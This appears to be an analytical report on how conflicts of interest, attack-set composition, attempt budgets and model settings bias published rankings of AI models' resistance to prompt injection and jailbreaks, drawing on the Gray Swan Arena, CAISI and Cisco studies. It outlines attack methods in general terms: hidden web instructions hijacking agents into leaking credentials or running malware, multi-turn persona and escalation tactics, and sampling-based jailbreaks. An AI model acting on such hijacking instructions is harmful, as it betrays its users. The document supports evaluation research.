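Developers that help write scenarios learn which tasks and harmful actions contestants will target, and could prepare their models accordingly. They could also gain an advantage unintentionally by suggesting situations that resemble their own training data. Dziemian and colleagues suggest a related reason why contestants succeeded less often in the coding scenarios, which used transcripts from real coding tools and so may have looked more like the models' safety training data. If the scenarios resembled one developer's safety training data more closely than another's, the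 ranking would be biased.

Co-authors can influence a paper's wording and emphasis, and Heres and colleagues suspected some drug companies of slanting their reports in this way. The abstract of the Arena paper names the best model, whose developer has three authors on the paper, and the worst, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developer has none. This is an ordinary way to report a range and gives no reason to think that anyone slanted the abstract, but it shows why authorship is worth disclosing.

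The attack data are probably the most valuable thing participants receive. Partner labs get the complete data on attacks against their own models and against open-weight models. The UK and US institutes get all the attack data. The public gets the testing software and 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model. Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark for others on request.

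Suppose 5% of contestants' attempts to break models A and B succeed, and half the attempts in the next contest reuse methods from the last one. Only A's developer has the data from the last contest, and uses it to block four-fifths of the reused attacks that would have succeeded. A's attack success rate falls to 3%, while B's stays at 5%. If real attackers also reuse old methods half the time, A has become safer and deserves its higher rank. If they mostly use new methods, the two models are still about equally easy to break, and the gap mainly reflects who received the data.

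There is a good case for these ties. Some developers run filters by default, and the organisers needed their cooperation to switch the filters off so that contestants could attack the models themselves. Meta could advise on hosting its model, and developers know what tasks their customers give to agents. Most importantly, the data let developers repair weaknesses that contestants have found. Withholding the data would protect the next ranking but leave people who use the models now exposed to those weaknesses.

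Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled them for each contestant, so contestants could not deliberately go easy on a particular company. This precaution does not address choices made before the contest or access to data after it.

The results do not follow the table closely. Meta supplied more authors than every other developer combined, yet its model was in the group that the paper describes as generally less robust. xAI supplied none, and its Grok 4 was among the stronger models. This is some evidence against a large advantage from taking part, but a moderate one would be almost impossible to detect among nine developers that differ in many other ways.

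### Government comparisons and national interest

A government institute can compare models without depending on fees from their developers, but its government may want one country's companies to win. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has, for example, compared American models with Chinese ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* states that its evaluation found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek more vulnerable to indirect prompt injection than leading US models. In some cases, attackers could more easily trick the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware or giving away users' login details.

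The US government has a stated interest in such comparisons. In its July 2025 plan, the administration wrote that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Evidence that Chinese models are unsafe could help American companies win customers. That evidence could also be accurate, and a government has a legitimate reason to warn people about insecure software.

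An evaluator can serve this interest through its choice of models to compare, since "leading US models" can refer to different sets of models. In the Arena, contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than any other model, including those from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. An evaluator using these results would have found the American model safer than DeepSeek's if it chose Claude to represent the US, but less safe if it chose Gemini. The results do not contradict CAISI's finding about DeepSeek, which came from a different test, but they do show that a comparison of a few models cannot support a general claim about two countries.

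CAISI also has a different relationship with American developers than with DeepSeek. An executive order in 2026 set up a framework for the federal government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily, so American developers who disliked a government comparison could refuse to submit their next models early. DeepSeek has no such leverage over tests of the open-weight models it has already released, because anyone can download and test them without the company's help.

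The Arena is only a partly independent check on CAISI's finding. The contestants did not know which models were Chinese, and the open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were generally less robust. But CAISI commented on the Arena's scenarios and scoring, contributed to the analysis and supplied three of the paper's authors.

A government with no leading AI company of its own might provide a better check if it could run the tests. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed new tasks and translations to the 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model, so its contribution does not count as independent confirmation of the results.

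### Remedies and who would pay for them

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, since the evaluator mostly has to write down what it already knows. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format with six kinds of information:

- who the auditors are;
- what they evaluated;
- how they did it;
- what access and resources they had;
- the integrity of the process, including how the auditors were chosen and paid;
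- who reviewed the work and how readers can seek corrections.

The card also asks evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they covered each item, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive reporting. The average was 1.25 for what was evaluated, 0.75 for the auditors' identity, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Three reports gave minimal information about integrity and the other 17 gave none.

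These scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so a low score does not mean that an evaluation was biased. Many of the reports also came from developers writing about their own models, where readers can guess who paid. Still, an outside evaluator could easily disclose more. A useful disclosure for a ranking would list the support from each developer, because a general statement that "industry" provided support leaves readers unable to see whose product the funder wanted to win, as it did in the statin trials.

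Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. A reader who learns that a developer provided 30% of an evaluator's income cannot tell how much to adjust the developer's score. A more ambitious remedy is to end direct payments from developers to evaluators.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an assessor that worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. They would like the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together. The Forum's report on third-party assessments endorses them "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The weakness of a voluntary fund is that an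 unhappy company can stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues make this point about Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on the company for further money.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a compulsory levy. An oversight body, which need not be part of government, would decide which evaluators qualify, while a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither the evaluators nor the companies would help govern the administrator. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. (Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that promote or provide AI evaluation, which might benefit from a levy.)

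The precedents they cite support only part of the plan. US public companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 for the US Food and Drug Administration to review their trial results, but they still run the trials. Wyeth paid for this independent review and still chose which trials to fund, including those comparing Effexor with Prozac.

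A levy would also reach only the companies within a government's jurisdiction. If an American fund paid for a ranking that included DeepSeek, American developers would be paying for a comparison with a competitor that contributed nothing. And a fund that supported every evaluator would itself become a powerful customer. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. Under a single compulsory fund, it would be easier to keep companies off the boards than to avoid dependence on one funder, unless evaluators kept other sources of income.

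Treating ranked developers equally would deal more directly with the ties in the Arena. The organiser could invite every developer to comment on the scenarios under the same rules, then send each one the attacks on its own models on the same day. This would take staff time, and each new recipient would add some risk of a leak. The organiser could also write some scenarios that no developer saw in advance, which would help separate general improvements from preparation for the test.

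Developers would not benefit equally from equal access to the data. A large developer could retrain its model within weeks, while a small one might lack the staff or computing power. A model that contestants rarely broke would also give its developer few examples to learn from, and users who had already downloaded an open-weight model might keep using the vulnerable version. Equal treatment therefore removes an advantage the evaluator created, but not those that developers already had.

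A rule against selling other services would address the conflicts of interest that security companies and consultants face. Koivula and Tlaie recount that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while checking its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred US auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They also endorse barring people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own its shares.

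The evaluator would lose business, and the public might lose rankings. If Gray Swan had to choose between selling private evaluations to AI developers and publishing rankings of their models, it might well drop the rankings unless a fund or foundation replaced the lost income. Splitting the business into two companies with the same owners would satisfy a narrow version of the rule but leave most of the incentive in place. A strict recusal rule would also shrink the already small supply of people who can do the work.

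Accreditation would let an outside body check an evaluator's competence, methods and conflicts of interest before the evaluator could use an official title. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the criteria and institutions for accrediting AI evaluators do not yet exist. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to use designated organisations. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five evaluators. Taxes, applicant fees or a levy could fund such schemes.

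An accredited evaluator could still choose a threat that suits one developer, since accreditation covers the organisation and not each decision in a ranking. Costly requirements could also keep out small critics with no ties to industry, while established firms with many such ties pass easily. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this risk by making the requirements proportionate to an evaluator's size, so that a small one could submit declarations of interest and detailed protocols without hiring a compliance team.

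### Auditor independence in Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and requires each such developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York ask developers to describe how they use third parties, but neither state requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

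The Illinois law requires auditors to be independent of the developers they audit. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, neither may have a financial interest in the other apart from payment for the audit, and that payment cannot depend on the result. On that description, an auditor with a separate consulting contract would probably not qualify. The auditor must also report any conflicts of interest, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

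But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which may hope to be hired again next year. A ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove that incentive. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so the state has limited means to check the auditor's work.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less demanding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the audits are to be independent and that federal legislation may follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms for companies as "police yourselves". In December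 the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the December commitments and notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The listed commitments do not define "external" in financial terms, restrict other business between auditor and developer, or specify who may choose the auditor. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that the Illinois law would disqualify.

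The Illinois rules also apply only to auditors that developers hire to check compliance with the state's law. They would not cover a ranking that Gray Swan, F5 or a government institute published on its own initiative, even if the same organisation had to meet the independence test for its audit work.

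## Choosing the attacks and the number of attempts

Even an evaluator with no stake in the result has to choose its attacks. It usually starts with a list of harmful goals, such as making an email agent leak a file. People or programs write attacks for each goal, try them on a model and revise the ones that fail. The evaluator keeps attacks that worked and runs all or a sample of them on every model in the ranking.

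An attack's source model is the model it was first developed against or found to work on. Transfer is the attack's success on any other model. As in the earlier example of the engineer, an attack set drawn mostly from one model is likely to be hardest on that model. But attacks also differ in strength. An attack that beats a well-defended model may beat most others too, while one that beats a weak model may fail on every model with better defenses. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena provides evidence of both effects.

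### The Arena contest

In the contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, all from 2025. Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as an email account, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The contestant controlled one piece of the material the agent read. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, left the user with no sign of it.

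Contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn.

Contestants saw each answer before deciding whether to send it for judging. They sent 67,634, and 8,648 of those attacks succeeded. The published attack success rate divides successes by all attempts, including those not sent for judging, which gives 3.2% overall. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the best model looks much weaker when measured by the number of scenarios in which contestants broke it at least once. They broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (another four belonged to a pilot round) and Gemini in all 37.

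Contestants chose which models to attack, so some models received more attempts than others. Gemini received about 19,600 and Opus about 12,000. The 50 most active contestants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, and if they had concentrated on one model, it could have ranked worse.

Dziemian and colleagues give several reasons to think that the order nevertheless reflects differences between the models. Contestants did not know the models' names, and the website's default model was effectively random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on models with more attackers. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for each model, and the order stayed largely stable throughout the contest. On several models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because contestants had found a method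 they could reuse. Every model except GPT-5.1, which joined late, received at least that many attempts.

The constant rates are the strongest of these reasons, because they suggest that another 7,600 attempts on Opus would have left its ASR about the same. The number of attackers is weaker evidence, since it does not measure their skill. Even without knowing a model's name, contestants could also tell that it was hard to break and move to an easier one. Differences in effort are unlikely to explain a seventeenfold gap between Gemini and Opus, but they could more easily explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

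The models were not all tested on the same scenarios either. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign 70B cannot process images, so they were not tested on the computer-use scenarios. Gemini had its highest ASR in those scenarios, 16.2%, compared with 8.9% in the tool scenarios. It would still have ranked last without them, but by a much smaller margin.

### From the contest to a reusable benchmark

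Running a new contest for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Gray Swan turned the successful attacks into a benchmark. For each pair of model and scenario, it took up to nine successful attacks. This produced 2,679 attacks, which Gray Swan ran once each on the 13 models and on two others. (The models that cannot process images faced 2,449.)

The sample could include only attacks that existed, and few existed against the models that were hardest to break. The benchmark contains 344 attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 44 (1.6% of the benchmark) that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Seven models that are generally easier to break (Gemini, the two Amazon Nova models and the four open-weight models) account for 1,888 attacks, or 70%. The contest figures imply about 1,700 successes against Gemini and 60 against Opus, a ratio of 28 to 1, which the limit of nine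 reduced to about 8 to 1.

The results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

| Source model | Attacks in the benchmark | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

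Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work only on the weak models. The matrix of results fits this explanation, though the experiment did not test it directly.

A benchmark made mostly of attacks on weak models therefore gives strong models an easy time. Opus scored 2.5%, which is about 67 successful attacks out of 2,679. At least 22 of the 67 must have come from the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus before. If each of the 13 source models counted equally, Opus's score would be at least 5%, twice the published figure. If the benchmark contained only attacks found on Opus, Opus would not even come first, because it would score at least 50% and some other model would score 44%. (With 44 attacks, that difference amounts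 to about three successes, so it is no evidence that the other model is safer.)

Opus also came first in the contest, where people could tailor their attacks to any model, so the composition of the attack set did not create its lead. But the composition does make the size of the lead hard to interpret. Opus's attack success rate of 2.5% was measured on a set of attacks that mostly beat other models, and someone who set out to attack Opus would not choose that set.

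The bottom of the table changed as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst model in the contest by a wide margin, but on the benchmark its ASR was 45%, while Nova 1 Premier had 51% and Qwen3 VL had 53%. Yet more of the benchmark's attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini than against any other model. One likely reason is that Gemini was especially vulnerable when operating a computer, but each of those eight scenarios could contribute at most nine attacks on it, however often contestants broke it there. Someone choosing between Gemini and Qwen would get opposite answers from the contest and the benchmark. Neither result is a mistake, because the contest measured how often people's attempts succeeded, while the benchmark measured how often proven attacks worked again.

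The benchmark's 2,679 attacks also include near-duplicates. Gray Swan removed exact duplicates, but one group of 63 attacks differs only in minor wording. One contestant wrote all 63 from a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that learned to block this template could improve its model's result on up to 63 attacks.

### How the mix of sources can reverse a ranking

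An invented example isolates the effect. Suppose models X and Y are equally robust. Every attack succeeds 60% of the time on its source model and 30% of the time on the other model. If 80% of the attack set comes from X and 20% from Y, the expected scores are:

X: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

Y: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%

The ranking of two models, X and Y, can depend on which one the attacks were developed against. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time on the model they were developed against and 30% of the time on the other. If 80% of the attacks were developed against X, they succeed 54% of the time on X and 36% on Y, so Y looks safer. If 80% were developed against Y instead, the rates are 36% on X and 54% on Y, and the ranking reverses although neither model has changed. In general, if a share w of the attacks was developed against X and the rest against Y, and attacks succeed at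 rate s on the model they were developed against and t on the other, the success rate on X exceeds that on Y by (2w − 1)(s − t). The gap disappears if the attacks are split evenly (w = 0.5) or transfer perfectly (s = t).

Leaving out each model's own attacks when scoring it fixes the problem in this example, where both models then score 30%. It works less well when the models differ in strength. Without its own 44 attacks, Opus would face only attacks found on weaker models, and its benchmark score would fall to 1.7% or less. The weaker models would still face the attacks found on Opus. This would replace the bias against Opus with a larger one in its favour.

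Researchers found the same problem before anyone ranked chatbots by safety. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied tests of reading and common-sense reasoning. They took four sets of questions and used a program to remove the ones that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 models. They then ranked all 18 on the questions that remained each time. Almost every model fell in the ranking when it had served as the filter, often by several places, and none rose. The weakest had no room to fall. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

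Part of that instability was noise. On two of the four sets, the strongest filters left questions so hard that every model scored between about 35% and 45%, close to guessing, so a few answers could change a model's rank. Phang and colleagues also found that strong filters selected questions whose answers human annotators disagreed on. A safety benchmark built from "successful" attacks could similarly collect borderline cases, including some that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

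*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), by Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, provides the best evidence that source models need not matter much. They used existing attack methods to generate a large pool of jailbreaks against four small open-weight source models, then picked the 500 prompts that broke the most of those models and ran them on other models. To check for bias, they rebuilt the set without the two Llama models and looked at larger or newer relatives of those models. One relative's attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 93.6% and another's from 7.0% to 5.6%, and both kept their ranks. When they left out the Gemma model instead, one of its relatives moved from fifth place to fourth and another stayed eighth.

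They also compared whole rankings of ten models, which contain 45 pairs. Leaving out any one family reversed two or three pairs. Even rebuilding the set without any of the original 500 prompts reversed only four.

The results probably differ from those of Phang and colleagues because of how the questions and attacks were selected. An attack that beats four models from three developers is likely to exploit a weakness that many models share, so it transfers well and s is close to t. A question or attack selected because it beat one model may exploit a quirk of that model. Zhang and colleagues also tested relatives of their source models, while the Arena benchmark ranks the source models themselves, which is a harder case.

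When most attacks succeed against most models, the models' scores bunch together, so choosing strong attacks may produce a test that separates the models less well. Their selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random sample from the pool, but the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap fell from 86.7% to 71.1%.

### How many tries the attacker gets

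The attempt budget can change a ranking even if the attacks are the same. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.01, 392 tries succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

The number 392 comes from a mismatched comparison of two jailbreak methods, which Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. Huang and colleagues had introduced Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established method that searches by computer for text to add to the request. For Generation Exploitation, they collected eight answers at each of 49 settings,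 392 in total, and kept the one that a scoring program rated most harmful. For GCG, they ran a 500-step search and then collected one answer.

Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but comparing 89% with 31% does not establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the GCG search produces a candidate attack at each of its 500 steps, so a fairer test could have tried 392 of those candidates.

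They also repeated part of the experiment with 100 requests, collecting 49 answers to each at every setting. The ASR stayed near 20% at almost every setting when they counted one answer per request, but it rose with the randomness of the answers when they counted a request as broken if any of its 49 answers was harmful. The more random settings spread the risk over more requests without making a typical answer more dangerous. Many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one, and 49 tries were enough to make success likely.

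In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling settings. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 tries, reported 88% for the best method on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

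A ranking of models has the same weakness if one model gets more tries than another. That can happen by accident, since an evaluator with a fixed budget can afford more tries on a cheap model than on an expensive one, and a provider may close the evaluator's account halfway through.

Even when every model gets the same number of tries, the ranking can depend on the number the evaluator picks. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of failing on each try, whatever the goal. Model B has a 50% chance of failing on each try for one goal in ten and never fails on the others. With one try per goal, A fails on an average of 2% of goals and B on 5%, so A looks safer. With 100 tries per goal, A fails at least once on an average of 87% of goals and B on 10%, so B looks safer.

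This also means an evaluator cannot predict what a persistent attacker would achieve by putting an average ASR into the formula. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an experiment with five harmful tasks and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average ASR was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. The chances must therefore have varied widely between attacks, and some attacks must have failed nearly every time.

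The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Someone who sends one company a document containing an attack may get a single attempt, while someone who puts the same text on a popular website gets an attempt with every agent that reads it. If an evaluator does not know which attacker its readers worry about, it can publish scores for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, for example, so that readers can check whether the ranking changes.

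### Single messages and longer conversations

An attacker can also use extra turns to respond to what the model says. Conley and Chang tested 15 proprietary models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, about 466 per model. In these conversations, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split a task into innocent-looking parts, take on a persona or escalate gradually. Cisco used the same testing software and banks of prompts for every model.

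Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 swapped places in the ranking. The single-prompt figure for Opus 4.6 below comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026).

| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, longer conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

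An evaluator could put either GPT-5.4 or Opus ahead by publishing only the single prompts, where GPT-5.4 did better, or only the conversations, where Opus did. But GPT-5.4's lead on single prompts could be due to chance. With 2,006 prompts per model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 points in Opus's favour to 1.9 in GPT-5.4's. Opus's 8.5-point lead in conversations is more certain, though less so than 466 attacks would suggest, because the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model and attacks in the same conversation are probably alike. Chance cannot plausibly explain the reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite. Nova's ASR was nearly twice Gemini's on single prompts but about a ninth of Gemini's in conversations.

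The two tests also differ in more than length, because Nova's ASR fell from 34.1% on single prompts to 7.9% in conversations. Extra turns alone cannot make an attacker less successful, since the attacker could send the single prompt first and stop if it worked. The conversations must therefore have used different goals or weaker openings, so the change in a model's score combines the effect of a longer conversation with the effect of a different attack set. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could start each conversation with one of the single prompts and record whether the attack succeeded at the first turn or later.

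The source of the prompts could also matter. Conley and Chang say that Cisco's team balanced broad coverage with prompts that had high success rates, but they do not name the models on which those prompts had worked. If many had worked on models related to Nova, that could explain some of Nova's poor score on single prompts.

### Fixed attacks and attacks adapted to each model

With a fixed attack set, every model is tested on the same prompts. Other people can repeat the test, and running it on a new model costs little. Zhang and colleagues argue for this design because attacks developed separately for each model may use unequal amounts of compute, and small changes in the set-up can greatly change the results.

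The drawback of testing with existing attacks is that real attackers adapt. CAISI tested how much this matters on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

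They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in a simulated workplace and tested them on the rest, so the increase did not come from fitting attacks to the test questions. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments. The model had resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but users could infer little from that improvement about how well it would resist a determined attacker.

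An adapted test can also mislead. CAISI's 81% describes one model after skilled people had studied it. Comparing that number with another model's 11% on the old attacks would penalise whichever model the testers had studied. The evaluator would have to put the same effort into every model, which is hard to do. Testers learn as they go, so the fifth model they attack may face better attacks than the first. The evaluator can reduce this problem by giving each tester the models in a different random order.

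A public contest is one way to adapt attacks to many models at once. CAISI values this because fixed benchmarks reveal less and less about models that already resist known attacks. But contest organizers don't control how much effort goes into attacking each model, as the unequal numbers of attempts on Gemini and Opus show, and contestants can reuse a method that worked on one model against another.

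A fixed set of attacks is suitable for checking whether a new model still falls for known attacks, or whether an update has made an old model worse. A ranking meant to show how well models resist a capable attacker needs attacks adapted to each model. An evaluator can combine the two designs by spending the same effort on finding new attacks against each model, then running all the successful attacks on every model. For each model, the evaluator should report the results of attacks found against that model separately from those of attacks found against other models, as in the Arena's source-by-target results.

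### Making the attack set fairer

The simplest way to balance the sources is to take the same number of attacks from each source model. In the Arena, that would have meant using 44 from each, or 572 in total, and discarding four-fifths of the benchmark. The evaluator could instead keep all the attacks and weight them so that each source counts equally. Each attack found on Opus would then count about eight times as much as one found on Gemini, and the scores would depend heavily on the 44 found on Opus. If half of those 44 succeed on some model, the margin of error on that part of its score is about 15 percentage points either way.

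Zhang and colleagues used source models that were not in the ranking, so that no ranked model was tested on attacks chosen because they beat it. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several source models or weighting the questions that each one selects. They warn that this takes more computing and would not stop the filter from favouring disputed questions.

Equal weights are not always correct. If most real attackers develop their methods on free open-weight models and then try them elsewhere, a realistic attack set should contain many such attacks, and the advantage this gives strong models is fair. An evaluator that makes this argument should state it in the threat model, with whatever evidence it has, since attacks developed on weak models can also dominate a set just because they were easy to collect.

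Before testing starts, the evaluator can set the same number of attempts, tester hours and amount of computing for every model. Making one of these equal can leave the others unequal, since a slow model allows fewer attempts per hour, so the evaluator has to decide which matters most for the threat and report the others. A contest organiser could assign people to models at random. It could also compare the models after the same number of attempts on each, which needs only the contest's existing records. Equal effort matters most for measures that grow with effort, such as the share of scenarios in which anyone broke the model.

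**Held-out attacks.** Developers can train on any attacks they receive, so the evaluator should withhold some. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that Gray Swan does this to protect future evaluations. Each developer gets the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, so the number withheld varies by developer. The four open-weight models supplied 957 of the benchmark's attacks and the three Claude models supplied 337, so Anthropic could receive 1,294, or 48% of the benchmark. For Amazon, whose Nova models broke more often, the figure would be 58%. A later score on the full benchmark would mix attacks that the developer could have trained on with attacks it had never seen. Reporting separate scores for the two groups would reveal any difference.

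The evaluator should also group the attacks by method or author before choosing the reserve. A random selection would probably give developers some of the 63 near-identical attacks and put the others in the reserve, which would then not be usefully secret. Reserves also become less useful over time, because attackers may discover the same methods independently. Dziemian describes a plan to refresh the benchmark every quarter through new contests.

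The evaluator can calculate the ranking in several ways: using the attacks as collected, weighting every source model equally, weighting every scenario equally, and leaving out each source model in turn. This takes little extra work because it needs no new tests. In the example of X and Y, the attacks as collected give 54% and 36%, but equal weights give 45% for both, so the evaluator should report a tie. If one model stays ahead under every reasonable weighting, the mix of sources is unlikely to explain its lead. If the order changes, the evaluator can publish a range of ranks for each model, such as "third to sixth", along with the data readers need to apply their own weights.

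## Fixing the model version and its settings

Even with a fair attack set, two evaluators can test a model of the same name and get very different scores. In Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, hidden instructions on web pages hijacked the model in 31.5% of attempts without the company's safeguards and 0.5% with them.

A ranking compares systems as they were configured on particular dates. Each system has a set of weights (the numbers that training produces), a reasoning mode, perhaps some filters, and often a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. The evaluator uses the model through either the developer's programming interface (API) or a consumer product such as a chat app. Any of these choices can change how developers rank.

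### Reasoning mode

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer, and customers can often switch this on or off. In the Cisco study of single prompts and longer conversations, Conley and Chang tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast both ways with the same software. In longer conversations, 88.3% of attacks succeeded with reasoning off, compared with 43.5% with it on. The rate for single prompts also fell, from 34.2% to 24.0%.

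Chance cannot explain the 45-point drop in conversations. Even if all the attacks within a conversation were effectively copies of one another, the margin of error would be only about 12 points.

The reasoning setting also determines which developer ranks last. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 73.4% in conversations, so an evaluator would rank xAI last after testing Grok only with reasoning off, but Google last after testing it only with reasoning on. Conley and Chang avoided this problem by listing both versions. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning is off by default, so the worse figure applies to customers who don't change the setting.

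Thinking does not always make a model more resistant to attack. In Anthropic's coding test, single attack attempts on Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded 7.0% of the time with thinking on and 17.4% with it off. In the browser test, they succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking on and 17.8% with it off. Thinking lowered the attack success rate for all four Claude models in the coding test but raised it for three of the four in the browser test. The two tests used different attacks, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.

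Testing models with different settings can reverse their ranking. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 beat the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 when both had thinking on and when both had it off. But Sonnet with thinking (12.7%) beat Opus without it (17.4%; lower is better).

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues switched thinking off to be fair to models that lack it, but made exceptions for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they later ran the Arena's benchmark on Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. The exception therefore probably helped Kimi's developer, Moonshot. If anything, the benefit was larger than this difference, because the benchmark includes attacks chosen because they had succeeded against the thinking version.

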